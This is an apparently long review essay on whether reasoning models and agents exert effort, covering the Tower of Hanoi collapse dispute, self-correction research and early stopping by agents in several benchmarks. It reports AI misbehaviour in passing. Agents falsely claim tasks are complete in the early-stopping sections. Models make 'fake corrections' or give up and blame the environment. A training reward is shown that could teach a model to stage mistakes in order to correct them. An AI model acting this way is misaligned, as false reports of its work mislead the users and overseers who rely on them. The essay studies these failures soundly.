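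Models sometimes give up on the problem itself, rather than just dropping one approach as they do when they underthink. Wang and colleagues cite a study by Anderson and colleagues in which reasoning models wrote "I give up" partway through puzzles from a radio quiz. *Can Large Language Models Reinvent Foundational Algorithms?* (2026) describes a slower decline in models that had to rediscover an algorithm after researchers made them unlearn it. Without feedback from a verifier, their responses became shorter and more generic each round, and in extreme cases the models stopped working on the problem or blamed the testing environment.

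### A puzzle with a known length

Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple (2025) reported in *The Illusion of Thinking* that reasoning models reduced their effort on hard problems while they still had plenty of tokens left. They used four puzzles that become harder as pieces are added. In one of them, the Tower of Hanoi, n discs sit on one of three pegs in order of size, with the largest at the bottom. The solver must move the whole stack to another peg, one disc at a time, without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. To do this, the solver moves the n − 1 smaller discs out of the way, moves the largest, and then moves the others back on top of it. Each extra disc therefore doubles the minimum number of moves and adds one, which gives 2^n − 1 moves for n discs.

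The other puzzles involve swapping red and blue checkers along a strip, ferrying pairs of actors and agents across a river, and restacking blocks. Shojaee and colleagues analysed 25 responses for each model and puzzle size, with a cap of 64,000 tokens, and used a program to check every move. Ordinary models did as well as reasoning models or better on small puzzles, but reasoning models did better on medium ones. Past a certain size, both kinds failed almost every time. On the Tower of Hanoi, the accuracy of reasoning models began to collapse at seven or eight discs.

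The number of reasoning tokens rose with puzzle size until about the point of collapse, then fell. The drop was clearest in OpenAI's o3-mini and milder in Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Shojaee and colleagues describe it as a reduction in reasoning effort and infer a fundamental limit on how these models scale. If the description is right, the models did less work on a harder problem with the same allowance.

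### Would the answer have fitted?

*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a short comment written mostly by Claude Opus, replied that the experiments measured output limits. Lawsen quotes a model's response from someone else's replication: "The pattern continues, but to avoid making this too long, I'll stop here". On this view, the model had the solution and stopped writing it out to keep the response short.

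Whether the solution would have fitted can be calculated. Lawsen estimates that writing one move takes 10 tokens, after checking with OpenAI's tokenizer, the software that divides text into tokens.

| Discs | Moves | Tokens for one full list | Share of the 64,000 cap | Full lists that fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 | 4% | 25 |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 | 16% | 6 |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 | 64% | 1 |
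| 15 | 32,767 | 327,670 | 512% | 0 |

With 15 discs, no model could have succeeded under the cap, because each move would have had to take fewer than two tokens. Twelve discs are a borderline case. One complete list of moves fits, but the prompt required the list in both the reasoning and the answer, and two copies would need 81,900 tokens. At eight discs, where the models were already failing, the list takes up a twenty-fifth of the cap, so the cap can't explain that failure, even allowing for a good deal of reasoning.

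The first version of Lawsen's comment assumed that models write out the whole list again after every move. That would take about 326,000 tokens for eight discs and put the limit at six or seven, close to the observed collapse. Commenters pointed out that models don't do this. In the corrected version, Lawsen puts the limit at 12 or 13 discs, which is slightly too high because 13 discs need 81,910 tokens, and concedes that most models collapsed well before it.

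In *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks*, Su, Marques and colleagues (2025) gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek models Tower of Hanoi puzzles with up to eight discs and a budget of 30,000 tokens. Success fell to nearly zero even though no response hit the limit, so the models are unlikely to have run out of room. They ran each case only once, so the exact thresholds at which performance fell are uncertain.

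Shojaee and colleagues also point to where the first mistake occurs. With eight discs it typically came around move 40 or 50 of 255, and with ten discs around move 100 of 1,023. A cap on output length cuts off the end of a list of moves, so it would not directly cause an illegal move near the beginning. In their revised paper they dropped the cases with more than 12 discs.

### The impossible crossings

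Lawsen's other main objection, that some of the river puzzles were impossible, was correct. In the puzzle, no actor may be near another agent unless their own agent is there too. Shojaee and colleagues had used a three-person boat with six or more pairs, and those cases have no solution. They limited the revised experiment to fewer than six pairs, and added that most models had already collapsed at three pairs, a solvable case that needs 11 crossings. Lawsen also claims that the models scored zero for correctly recognising that the larger puzzles were impossible, but quotes no response in which a model did so.

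*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues, 2025) repeated the experiment with Gemini 2.5 Pro on solvable cases only. The model easily solved puzzles with a two-person boat, including the three-pair case, and puzzles with a four-person boat, even with 100 pairs. It struggled most with four or five pairs and a three-person boat.

The 100-pair result is less impressive than it sounds because a boat for four allows a simple routine. Two pairs cross and one pair comes back, repeating until everyone is over after 197 crossings. But the result shows that length alone doesn't make a model stop or go wrong. The difficult cases have short solutions with little margin for error.

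### Small errors and long lists

A model can know how to solve the Tower of Hanoi and still fail because it makes a mistake somewhere in a long list of moves. If it gets each move right with probability p, its chance of a perfect list for n discs is p^(2^n − 1). DeepSeek-R1 solved 18.2 per cent of its eight-disc puzzles, which corresponds to about 99.3 per cent accuracy per move. At that rate it would solve 66 per cent of six-disc puzzles, 43 per cent at seven discs and 3 per cent at nine. With a 3 per cent success rate, 25 attempts would all fail more than two times in five, so an experiment of this size could easily record a complete collapse.

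*A model of errors in transformers* (2026) tests this idea on the Tower of Hanoi by keeping the number of discs at ten and asking only for the first c moves, so that increasing c lengthens the answer without changing the size of the puzzle. The discs have shuffled labels so that a model can't recite a memorised solution. Accuracy collapsed as c grew, in line with the paper's formula for accumulating random errors.

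When Lawsen asked models for a short program that prints the solution to the 15-disc Tower of Hanoi, they almost always wrote a correct one in under 5,000 tokens, although Lawsen ran too few trials for firm statistics. Shojaee and colleagues, on the other side of the dispute, found that putting the solving algorithm in the prompt barely helped. Both results make sense if the models already knew the method but had difficulty carrying it out by hand hundreds of times. So a correct program is good evidence that a model knows the algorithm, but it doesn't show that the model could have written out every move.

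Shojaee and colleagues reject a related explanation, that random sampling of tokens causes the collapse. They ran DeepSeek-R1 at temperature zero, where the software always takes the highest-scoring token, and the model still collapsed at eight discs. This rules out random sampling as the main cause, but a model also makes an error whenever its highest-scoring token is wrong.

Their better evidence against a constant error rate is that Claude 3.7 Sonnet made its first mistake before move 50 with 12 discs but got past move 100 without one with 10 discs. If every move carried the same risk, adding discs wouldn't make the first mistake come earlier. The larger puzzle made the model less accurate from the start. The model may have worked less carefully, or it may have found the layout harder to track.

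If models failed because they preferred short answers, getting them to write more should help. Guo and colleagues tested this on rearrangement puzzles. Encouraging longer reasoning made almost no difference, and training on worked solutions of the ideal length gained only 0.9 percentage points. They had estimated that a preference for brevity would produce gains of more than ten points from the encouragement and at least five from the training. Those thresholds are their own, but the gains are small even without them.

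### Newer models

The collapse also occurs in newer models. In *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026) tested six models, including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro Preview, on nine puzzles. Accuracy was high on small puzzles but often dropped by more than half once the puzzles passed a certain size. Longer reasoning did not reliably help.

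Utsho and colleagues treat an abrupt collapse as a sign that models rely on surface patterns, because they expect genuine reasoning to degrade gradually. Their own formula for the Tower of Hanoi, the same power of p, undermines this test, since it gives a sharp fall even for a model that follows the right algorithm and makes occasional mistakes.

*Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning* (2026) found a similar collapse in frontier models on problems built from circuits of growing depth, although every request at the greater depths ran to completion. Letting the models write and run code largely prevented the collapse. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) notes that an error rate of one in 1,000 would be excellent on an ordinary test but guarantees failure over thousands of consecutive steps. It reports that a system called MAKER completed a task of just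 over a million steps, the number of moves twenty discs need, without a mistake. MAKER is a system built around language models, so its success is weak evidence of what one model can write in a single response.

### Stopping with room to spare

Once the cap no longer explained the collapse, Lawsen argued that the models were choosing to stop early, perhaps because they misjudged how much they could write. They would then be like a pupil who hands in her exam half an hour early because she is wrong about when it ends. If so, the original claim that the models used less effort than they could have is correct, although the word "effort" may suggest laziness when the fault is poor calibration.

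Stopping early doesn't explain most of the failures either. A model that cuts its answer short leaves a list of moves that is correct up to that point, but Shojaee and colleagues recorded illegal moves. The comment's only evidence that models abbreviate is one sentence quoted from a replication on social media. Some responses surely end this way, but the comment doesn't show how many.

The fall in reasoning tokens is harder to interpret. Lawsen cites commenters who say that on large puzzles models skip the intermediate steps and go straight to the final list. If a model drafts an eight-disc solution three times in its reasoning but writes a ten-disc solution only in its answer, its reasoning gets shorter while its answer gets four times as long. Measuring effort by reasoning tokens alone would then overstate the drop, because part of it comes from the model writing its solution in a different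 place.

The replication with Gemini 2.5 Pro offers some evidence that the drop in token use is real. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues split the Tower of Hanoi into short stages and asked for only a few moves at a time, so no stage needed a long answer. The model still failed consistently with about eight discs or more, and the tokens it used per request fell at about the same point. A run that fails at an early stage ends sooner, which lowers its total tokens but doesn't affect the average per request.

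Dellibarda Varela and colleagues conclude that the model gives up when it implicitly recognises a task as beyond it. But in a second experiment, when two copies of the model took turns on the puzzle, token use stayed high even though they did worse, often moving discs back and forth without end. The researchers suggest that these copies thought the puzzle was solvable. The only evidence for either belief is the token count it is supposed to explain, so the reasoning is circular.

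The dispute settled the narrower question of whether the models ran out of room. The token cap made the largest Tower of Hanoi puzzles impossible, and the boat was too small for the largest river crossings, but the models were failing well before either limit. Small errors over a long list of moves explain much of that earlier failure without any drop in effort. It remains unclear whether models also tried less hard as the puzzles grew, because we would expect a shorter chain of thought both from a model that gave up and from one that stopped writing drafts.

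## Does self-correction show that a model is trying?

Self-correction looks like better evidence of trying than the length of a chain of thought. When a pupil crosses out a wrong line in a sum and corrects it, she has responded to a particular mistake, which she couldn't have done just by writing more. Harding and Sharadin's behavioural test suggests a way to tell whether a model is also responding to its mistakes. If it is looking for errors, its revisions should change when the error changes and stay the same when only the wording does. The model may instead have learned from its training text to write "wait, let me check" at intervals, whether or not anything is wrong.

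Researchers use the term "self-correction" for several situations. In revision after outside feedback, a person, a tool or another model supplies information about the answer, such as the result of a failed software test. In revision on request, someone asks the model to look again without saying whether it was right. In unprompted revision, a reasoning model rechecks an earlier step in its chain of thought. Revision after outside feedback gives the weakest evidence that a model is trying to find errors, because the feedback already identifies them. Similarly, a pupil who corrects an answer her teacher marked wrong hasn't shown that she would have checked it herself.

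### Reviewing an answer on request

Early results were discouraging. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, found that models struggled to correct their reasoning without outside feedback and sometimes did worse after reviewing it. Other researchers found that models could often fix an error when told where it was, but had trouble finding it themselves. *Cross-Context Review* (2026) cites later work in which the review prompt itself biased models into replacing right answers with wrong ones.

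Accuracy can rise after a review even if the model hasn't checked anything. Suppose a model answers two-option questions and then switches one answer in five at random. If 30 per cent of its first answers were right, it changes 6 per cent of all its answers from right to wrong and 14 per cent from wrong to right, so accuracy rises by 8 percentage points. If 70 per cent were right, accuracy falls by 8 points. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) found roughly this pattern on HotpotQA, a question-answering benchmark. Reviewing tended to help when most of a model's candidate answers were wrong and often hurt when half or more were right. A better sign of checking is that the model changes a larger share of its wrong answers than of its right ones.

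Some current models seem to do this. In *SIRIS* (2026), models judge whether a research recommendation still holds when the simulator behind it contains errors, and then review their choices. GPT-5.6 Sol corrected 31 choices and introduced 10 errors. GPT-5.6 Terra corrected 17 and introduced 15, so its review changed many answers but improved its judgment score by only one point.

### Training a model to correct itself

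Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, tried to teach a model to revise its answers on request. Training on example corrections had failed because the model's behaviour collapsed, and a base model's second answers tend to stay close to its first. Their method, SCoRe, uses reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model toward outputs that earn a reward. Stage I rewards only the second answer and penalises the model if its first answers drift from those of the original model, so that the second answer is no longer a near copy of the first. Stage II then trains both answers together.

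*Benchmarks Don't Talk Back* (2026), which reimplemented SCoRe, gives the rewards. Between attempts, the model reads a message that begins "There might be an error in the solution above", whether or not there is one. In Stage II each correct answer earns 1 point, and the second answer also earns a progress bonus:

α (r₂ − r₁), with α = 10

Here r₁ and r₂ are the points for the first and second answers. A model earns 11 points for correcting a wrong answer, 2 for being right twice, and none for being wrong twice. It loses 9 for changing a right answer to a wrong one. It can't gain from the bonus by changing every answer, because it loses as much of the bonus on a right answer as it gains on a wrong one. To do well, it has to tell which of its answers are wrong, and the message doesn't indicate that.

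With the same numbers, training could also teach a model to fake corrections. If the bonus were credited to the first answer, a model would earn more reward by making a deliberate mistake and then correcting it than by being right twice. Attaching the bonus to the second answer reduces this risk. Training can also make a model doubt itself too much. *Teaching Large Reasoning Models Effective Reflection* (2026), which trains reasoning models to turn superficial reflection into real correction, warns that its method can make a model try to correct already valid steps.

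### The same mistake in someone else's words

When a model leaves an error alone, it may lack the knowledge to fix it or may simply not use that knowledge. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, separates the two by putting the same error in different places. In one condition, the user's message contains a question and a wrong answer, such as "1 + 1" and "3". In the other, the wrong answer stands at the start of the model's own response, and the model continues from there. The blind spot is

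1 − (accuracy with the error in the model's response) / (accuracy with the error in the user's message)

Tsui measures a model's blind spot as the percentage by which its accuracy falls when an error is its own rather than the user's. A model that reaches the right answer 80 per cent of the time when the error is the user's, and 20 per cent when it is its own, has a blind spot of 75 per cent. Tsui used 286 trivial questions, 1,313 school mathematics problems with planted reasoning errors, and 448 problems with real errors from other models' solutions. The blind spot averaged 64.5 per cent across 14 open models that were not trained to reason.

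Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the self-correction blind spot by 89.3 per cent on average. With its reasoning mode switched off, Qwen3-32B recovered from 4.5 per cent of the errors in its own responses. Adding "Wait" raised this to 79.3 per cent, close to the 89.4 per cent it reached with reasoning switched on. By Harding and Sharadin's definition, Qwen3-32B was probably able to correct many of these errors but did not try to.

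Moving the error also changes what kind of reply would be natural, which weakens the comparison. A user who sends a sum with a wrong answer invites a correction, whereas a response that has just given its answer looks finished. Tsui therefore limits the claim to the effect of conversational role. *The Self-Correction Illusion* (2026) offers some evidence that attribution itself matters. Presenting a claim as someone else's writing made models flag more errors than telling them to distrust themselves or repeating the claim in their own reasoning did. The samples were small, at 30 per setting, and models that already flagged most errors gained little.

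Tsui traces the blind spot to training data. In typical training data for models that don't reason, the median example contains no correction words such as "wait" or "however". In two large sets of reasoning models' output, the medians are 30 and 170, and reasoning models have a small blind spot or none. Training an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on 5,306 examples from such a set cut its blind spot by 76 per cent. The gain appeared on mathematical tests, though over 98 per cent of the training examples were not mathematical. So the model learned a general habit of going back over its text, which let it use arithmetic it already had. A learned way of writing can therefore lead to real checking.

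The blind spot explains few of the errors that models make on their own. When Tsui showed models their own uncorrected mistakes as if they were the user's text, the models caught only 4.3 to 10.8 per cent. They may not have been able to catch the rest. *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor* (2026) found that four open models solved fewer than 40 per cent of problems even when the researchers showed them where the error was.

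### Changing the error and changing the wording

von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, come close to running the behavioural test on revision itself. They took correct chains of thought from nine open reasoning models, cut each at one of five points, edited the text, and had the same model continue eight times. Six of the seven edits changed only the latest step. They included a wrong step, an invented mathematical fact, a passage from Wikipedia, random characters, and a correct step written by another model. The seventh paraphrased all the reasoning up to that point while keeping its meaning.

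Most models recovered from nearly all the edits. Another language model marked which of the 20 sentences after each edit expressed doubt about the reasoning so far. In unedited reasoning, 15.3 per cent of sentences did. The share rose after every kind of edit except the paraphrase, most after noise and errors and least after the correct step, and returned to normal within about five sentences.

One model's responses show why counting the word "wait" is a poor test. After a correct step from another model, it wrote "Wait", worked through an example and accepted the step. After an invented fact about multiples of nine, it also wrote "Wait", but rejected the fact and returned to the equation in the problem. Because the reasoning after the word depended on whether the inserted step was true, it counts as checking by the first half of the test, though the word alone does not.

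The paraphrase kept the mathematics the same but removed hedges such as "let me see", and the models carried on in the more confident style. The share of doubtful sentences fell to about 7 per cent, and seven of the nine models wrote less. The paraphrase also lowered accuracy more consistently than any other edit, including the planted errors. Removing a hedge may also remove information about how sure the model was, but a model that checked a step because of its content would check it in either style.

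The text of a model's reasoning can also misrepresent whether the model has corrected an error. *FoE* (2026) inserted messages into reasoning to signal an error and found some "fake corrections", in which the model edited its words but continued with the original faulty logic. Models can also reach the right answer without visibly correcting an error. Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, planted arithmetic errors such as 3 + 4 = 6 in the reasoning of three models from the DeepSeek-R1 family. On school mathematics problems, 55 to 78 per cent of the responses left the error in the chain of thought but gave the right final answer, and fewer than 6 per cent corrected it openly. In one case the chain of thought concluded $20, but the reply gave the correct answer, $18. Qwen3-4B, by contrast, corrected 42.7 per cent of the planted errors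 in its reasoning on the same problems and 81.9 per cent on a harder set.

Planted errors make models look better at correcting mistakes than they are. On the original problems, where any mistake was the model's own, the four models tested gave a right reply after wrong reasoning in only about 5 to 11 per cent of cases. Von Recum and colleagues used only problems that every model had already solved, so a model that rejected the planted step could usually work out the right one. A model's own mistakes tend to occur on problems that are hard for it, where checking may repeat the misunderstanding that caused the mistake.

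### Signals inside the model

A model may also carry information about its errors that doesn't appear in its text. In *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) split chains of thought into segments that each ended in an intermediate answer. They trained a probe, a small classifier, to predict from the last layer's hidden state at the end of each segment whether the answer was right. They scored the probe by the area under the ROC curve, which is the chance that it rates a random right answer above a random wrong one. Guessing scores 0.5. The probes scored above 0.7 on problems like those used in training, and one model's probe scored above 0.9 on AIME problems. A similar probe on a model not trained to reason did much worse.

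Zhang and colleagues then stopped a model's reasoning at the first answer that the probe rated at least 85 per cent likely to be right. Accuracy on MATH was 88.2 per cent, compared with 88.6 per cent for full runs, and the model used about 24 per cent fewer tokens. The model therefore often kept rechecking answers when its hidden state already indicated that they were right. This counts against the idea that the model rechecks answers because it needs to, though a careful person also checks answers she is fairly sure of.

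The probe's success doesn't show that the model uses the information, since the probe learned to detect it from right answers that the researchers supplied. The signal also isn't a general indicator of correctness. A probe trained on school arithmetic problems scored only 0.56 on logic puzzles.

Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, tested whether such a signal helps a model to correct itself. Their probe separated right from wrong reasoning with a score of 0.95 for one small Qwen model, although models stated nearly the same confidence in both cases, 4.87 out of 5 for right reasoning and 4.55 for wrong. Asking two small models to retry every problem lowered accuracy by three points, and asking them to retry only the problems they had got wrong raised it by one. Yuan and colleagues conclude that the signal is a readout of how well the computation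 went and can't be used to repair it. They also describe the models as concealing what they know, but the evidence doesn't support this, because a model may fail to report a signal that it has never learned to use. Part of the signal may also reflect how hard the problem is. Among attempts at the same problem, the probe rated wrong ones as more likely to be errors in several models, but the difference was small in one and absent in the only reasoning model.

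### Banning the word "wait"

If words such as "wait" help a model check its answers, preventing it from writing them should make it perform worse. Wang, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Wait, We Don't Need to "Wait"!*, set the scores of "wait", "hmm", "but", "check", "verify" and a dozen similar words so low that the model practically never wrote them. The table shows results for three models trained by reinforcement learning.

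| Model | AMC 2023 accuracy (%), normal → banned | AIME 2025 accuracy (%), normal → banned | AIME 2025 tokens, normal → banned |
|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | 91.3 → 95.5 | 66.7 → 68.0 | 15,240 → 10,548 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 90.0 → 96.0 | 59.3 → 62.7 | 16,257 → 12,490 |
| Qwen3-32B | 97.5 → 96.7 | 66.7 → 64.4 | 14,987 → 12,930 |

Accuracy hardly suffered, and four of the six figures improved. Some of the improvement may come from the 32,768-token cap, because Wang and colleagues marked any run that reached it as wrong, and shorter reasoning reaches it less often. The models evidently didn't need the banned words, but they still checked their work without them. In one example, Qwen3-32B noticed that one solution of its equation was spurious, discarded it, and tested the remaining one in both original equations. The normal run derived essentially the same algebra five times. The result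 suggests that many of the reflections were unnecessary, but it doesn't show that the models can do without checking.

Smaller Qwen3 models, trained on the output of larger ones, lost more than 12 points on AIME 2025 under the same ban. The banned words seem to have become part of how these models solve problems. This is consistent with the loss of accuracy after paraphrasing, since several of the models that von Recum and colleagues tested also learned from a larger model's reasoning.

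The word "wait" also introduces different kinds of reflection. *Efficient Reasoning Through Suppression of Self-Affirmation Reflections in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) found that the model gives the word a lower probability when the reflection only confirms earlier work than when it does something else. Suppressing only the low-probability cases shortened responses without reducing performance.

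### Real checking or a learned manner

The main evidence that self-correction is a learned manner of writing is that reflection seldom changes the answer. *First Try Matters* (2025) examined the successive answers within chains of thought from eight models. Over 90 per cent of reflections confirmed the previous answer, and usually less than 2 per cent corrected a wrong one. *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* (2025) found that DeepSeek-R1's checks after its first answer fixed only five failed answers, all by changing the format. *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?* (2025) gives one example of a verification step that researchers could alter with almost no effect on the model's confidence in its answer.

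A low rate of correction is weak evidence that a model isn't trying, because a model that is usually right the first time should mostly confirm its answers. Stronger evidence is that the models sometimes repeated wrong answers unchanged, and that they reflected more on easy problems than on hard ones. Someone who checked because she expected mistakes would check the hard problems more.

However, a model's comments on its own steps are related to whether those steps are correct. *ReasoningFlow* (2026) found that steps were correct 78.1 per cent of the time when the model then approved of them, 66.2 per cent when it expressed uncertainty and 45.6 per cent when it rejected them. If self-correction were a habit unconnected with errors, the three figures would be similar. The criticism is still unreliable, since nearly half the rejected steps were correct.

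Models can also revise an answer without writing out any reasoning. *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models* (2026) studied a model that works through questions in its hidden states. In 32 per cent of cases, the model settled on one option for several steps and then switched to another. The option it dropped was the wrong answer closest in meaning to the question 72 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent expected by chance. It ended on the right answer in 52 per cent of the switches. The model can't have been copying a style of writing, and it usually switched away from a particular kind of mistake.

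According to the survey by Hu and colleagues, reflection mainly confirms answers when the model is used, but including it in the training data improves the model's first attempts. A model that has learned from many corrected mistakes may then make fewer of them, so the number of corrections can't measure effort, because it can fall as skill rises. A tester can learn more by planting an error in reasoning that the model is able to complete, then comparing how the model responds to the original passage and to a reworded version in separate runs. A model that repairs the error in both versions is trying to get the answer right, but the repair doesn't show how much more work it could have done.

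## Why do agents stop before the work is done?

How long an agent keeps working is another proxy for effort. An ordinary answer takes one response, but an agent may take hundreds of steps, and the model largely decides when the job is done. An agent stops early when it ends its own run with work undone and allowance unused. It may have given up, but it may also believe the work is finished or be unable to find the next step, or the harness may have treated a passing remark as a final answer.

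### How a run ends

An agent runs in a loop. The model writes a message asking for one or more tool calls, the harness runs them and adds the results to the text, and the model writes again. The loop ends when the model replies without a tool call or calls a special "finish" tool. It also ends when the run reaches a hard cap, or when something in the harness breaks, such as the connection to the model.

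Three benchmarks from 2026 recorded how failed runs ended. *BABA-Bench* (Vasudevan, Mehta and Sweeney, 2026) had 14 models act as patient advocates in 47 simulated cases, each based on a real one. In one case, the agent must find out which insurer will pay for a new walker, get a prescription and order the walker, with the patient's permission at each stage. *SkillHorizon* (Liu, Su and colleagues, 2026) gave five models 1,050 tasks in simulated businesses, such as publishing a set of documents that depend on one another. The tasks ran up to about a million tokens, counted as those that passed between a scripted solver and its tools. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) gave 17 models 46 long command-line jobs, such as repairing broken software or reproducing a published result.

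| Benchmark | Hard cap | Failed runs | Ended by the agent | Reached the cap | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BABA-Bench | 150 actions | 1,053 | 744 | 219 | 90 |
| SkillHorizon | Tool calls, scaled to the task | 2,826 | 2,558 | 169 | 99 |
| Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench | 90 minutes | 660 | 124 | 518 | 18 |

The agent ended 71 per cent of the failed runs in BABA-Bench and about 90 per cent in SkillHorizon, but only 19 per cent in Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench, where timeouts ended nearly four in five. Li and colleagues' breakdown for Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench leaves out 72 of the 732 failures (782 runs, 50 of which passed). Even if the agent had ended all 72, timeouts would still account for 71 per cent of failures.

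### Why the counts differ

The caps left agents very different amounts of room. Vasudevan and colleagues used a program to check that each case had a safe route to a full solution before admitting it to BABA-Bench. The median route took 16 operations and the longest 45, so the cap of 150 actions left room for many detours. In SkillHorizon, an agent could make as many tool calls as the scripted solver made, plus half the number of its business operations. If the solver made 200 calls and 120 of them were business operations, the agent could make 260. Successful runs typically used 8 to 12 per cent more calls than the solver, so this cap seldom mattered either.

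Li and colleagues ran DeepSeek V4 Pro on their tasks for 90 minutes at a time and adjusted the tasks until they were challenging but solvable in principle. The time limit was therefore part of the difficulty. Runs that timed out were mostly far from finished, with average scores between 0.10 and 0.35 out of 1, depending on the model.

A tight time limit also hides early stopping. An agent that would have quit after two hours with the job half done counts as a timeout in a 90-minute test. The many timeouts show that the agents were still working when time ran out, but not that they would have kept working until the job was done.

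Models also differ in how soon they stop. In BABA-Bench, Gemini 3.7 Flash averaged 46 steps per case, and all 87 of its failed runs ended before the cap of 150 actions. Inkling, a model from Thinking Machines Lab, averaged 127 steps and reached the cap in 54 per cent of its runs. But it completed only 8 per cent of its cases, compared with 38 per cent for Gemini. Claude Opus 5 completed the most, 82 per cent, with an average of 71 steps.

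The effect of task length is clearest in SkillHorizon. The table gives medians for failed runs in which the agent submitted a final answer. Lengths are in thousands (K) or millions (M) of tokens.

| Task length | Gemini 3.8 Flash: work done (%) | Gemini 3.8 Flash: allowance unused (%) | GPT-5.6 Sol: work done (%) | GPT-5.6 Sol: allowance unused (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64K | 66.7 | 18.1 | 66.7 | 8.7 |
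| 128K | 66.1 | 24.3 | 50.0 | 12.0 |
| 256K | 25.0 | 44.7 | 45.6 | 14.5 |
| 512K | 3.2 | 90.8 | 34.2 | 25.9 |
| 1M | 1.2 | 96.1 | 17.1 | 53.9 |

Part of the rise in unused allowance could come from the allowance growing with the task. An agent that always stopped after 150 calls would leave a quarter of a 200-call allowance unused, and 95 per cent of a 3,000-call one. But Gemini also seems to have achieved less in absolute terms on longer tasks. In the logistics tasks it completed on average more than 15 of 16 bookings at the shortest length, and about one of 224 to 320 at the longest. These figures may miss some preparatory work, because bookings count only once the simulated system accepts them.

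One SkillHorizon run is a good test case for the possible explanations. GPT-5.6 Sol had to publish 81 linked pages, but it submitted a final answer after completing 11 of them and using 172 of its 1,715 permitted tool calls.

### Taking the work to be finished

An agent that wrongly thinks it has finished will stop early, no matter how willing it is to work. To see how often this happens, Vasudevan and colleagues had reviewers read the summary that each agent wrote when it finished, without knowing the model or the result. Of 717 summaries that clearly claimed the case was complete, 233 (32 per cent) came from runs with required outcomes still missing. Clear claims by Claude Opus 5 were right 88 per cent of the time, and those by Claude Haiku 4.5 only 30 per cent. The labels are somewhat uncertain, because the first two reviewers' agreement was 0.48 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.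 Other reviewers settled the disagreements.

False claims of completion are common, but they can't account for most early stops. Even if all 233 false claims came from the 744 runs that the agent ended early, they would cover less than a third of those runs. In the rest, the agent stopped without clearly claiming to be done. In 34 per cent of summaries, the agent mixed finished and unfinished work.

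How often agents falsely claim success depends heavily on the setting. Vasudevan and colleagues cite a study by Laksh Advani that measured this on a benchmark with a simulated customer. Agents wrongly reported success in 45 to 48 per cent of failures where only the agent could act on the system, and in 3 per cent where the customer could act on it too. A customer who can try the result is perhaps more likely to point out that it doesn't work.

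Sometimes the agent had little chance of noticing what was missing. Li and colleagues found 14 runs that stopped on their own after scoring at least 0.75 out of 1. Seven of these runs were by different models on the same task, and they stopped with scores between 0.80 and 0.87 and about 20 minutes left. Since all seven models fell short on the same task, the missing part was probably hard to see. Most of the score in this benchmark comes from hidden tests on harder inputs than the visible tests use, so an agent could pass every check available to it and still fail. Li and colleagues blame weak self-verification, which is fair in that the agents could have used the remaining time to write harder tests of their own, though nothing they could see showed that they needed to.

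### Not finding the next step

An agent may also stop because it doesn't know how to continue, even when it knows the work is incomplete. Vasudevan and colleagues tested this by giving two models the verified route for each case while keeping the cap, the tools and the case the same. The share of runs completed rose from 38 to 97 per cent for Gemini 3.7 Flash and from 52 to 98 per cent for Muse Spark 1.2. Models that were just unwilling to do this sort of work would not have improved so much.

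Obstacles don't seem to have stopped the agents. Vasudevan and colleagues had added delays, deadlines, unanswered calls and irrelevant organisations to make the cases realistic. When they removed these, Muse Spark's completion rate rose by only two points and Gemini's fell by eight.

The unfinished work supports the same explanation. Of the 834 failed runs that ended before the cap, 688 still had some fact, document or status to obtain. None of the 42 runs completed one case, in which a woman needs a replacement for her broken walker and help with groceries. The brief includes the instruction "Do not stop at finding equipment or starting a request," and the verified route takes 27 operations, far fewer than the cap allows. Telling an agent to persist evidently doesn't show it how to finish the task.

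The experiment has two limits as a test of effort. First, a verified route is also a checklist, so it prevents the agent from misjudging whether the work is complete as well as removing the difficulty of finding the way. Second, searching for a route itself takes effort. Gemini 3.7 Flash left about 100 of its 150 actions unused in an average run, and could have used them to ask more people. Vasudevan and colleagues built the cases so that no safe action closes off another safe route, so an agent with actions left could usually have found something useful to do. When they lowered Gemini's reasoning setting, its completion rate fell from 38 to 26 per cent, so some of the searching depends on how much the model reasons.

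This explanation doesn't fit the run with 81 pages. Each page needs much the same procedure: fetch the current versions of the pages it depends on, calculate its terms with a supplied script, send it for review, publish it and update a tracker. GPT-5.6 Sol had already done this 11 times. Later pages draw on more of the earlier ones, but the model had most of its allowance left for the extra work.

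### A filling context window

The text a model must read grows with every tool call, and a model close to the end of its context window might hurry to wrap up. Harnesses delay this through compaction, which replaces older text with a summary. Liu and colleagues set compaction to begin at an estimated 200,000 tokens, in a system that could hold 480,000. The run with 81 pages stopped before any compaction, so its text had filled less than half the available space.

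In BABA-Bench, little text accumulates in the context window. After each action, the harness rebuilds a file of what the agent has found and done, and shows the model only that file and the eight most recent exchanges. The agents still ended most of their failed runs early, so early stopping doesn't require a nearly full window.

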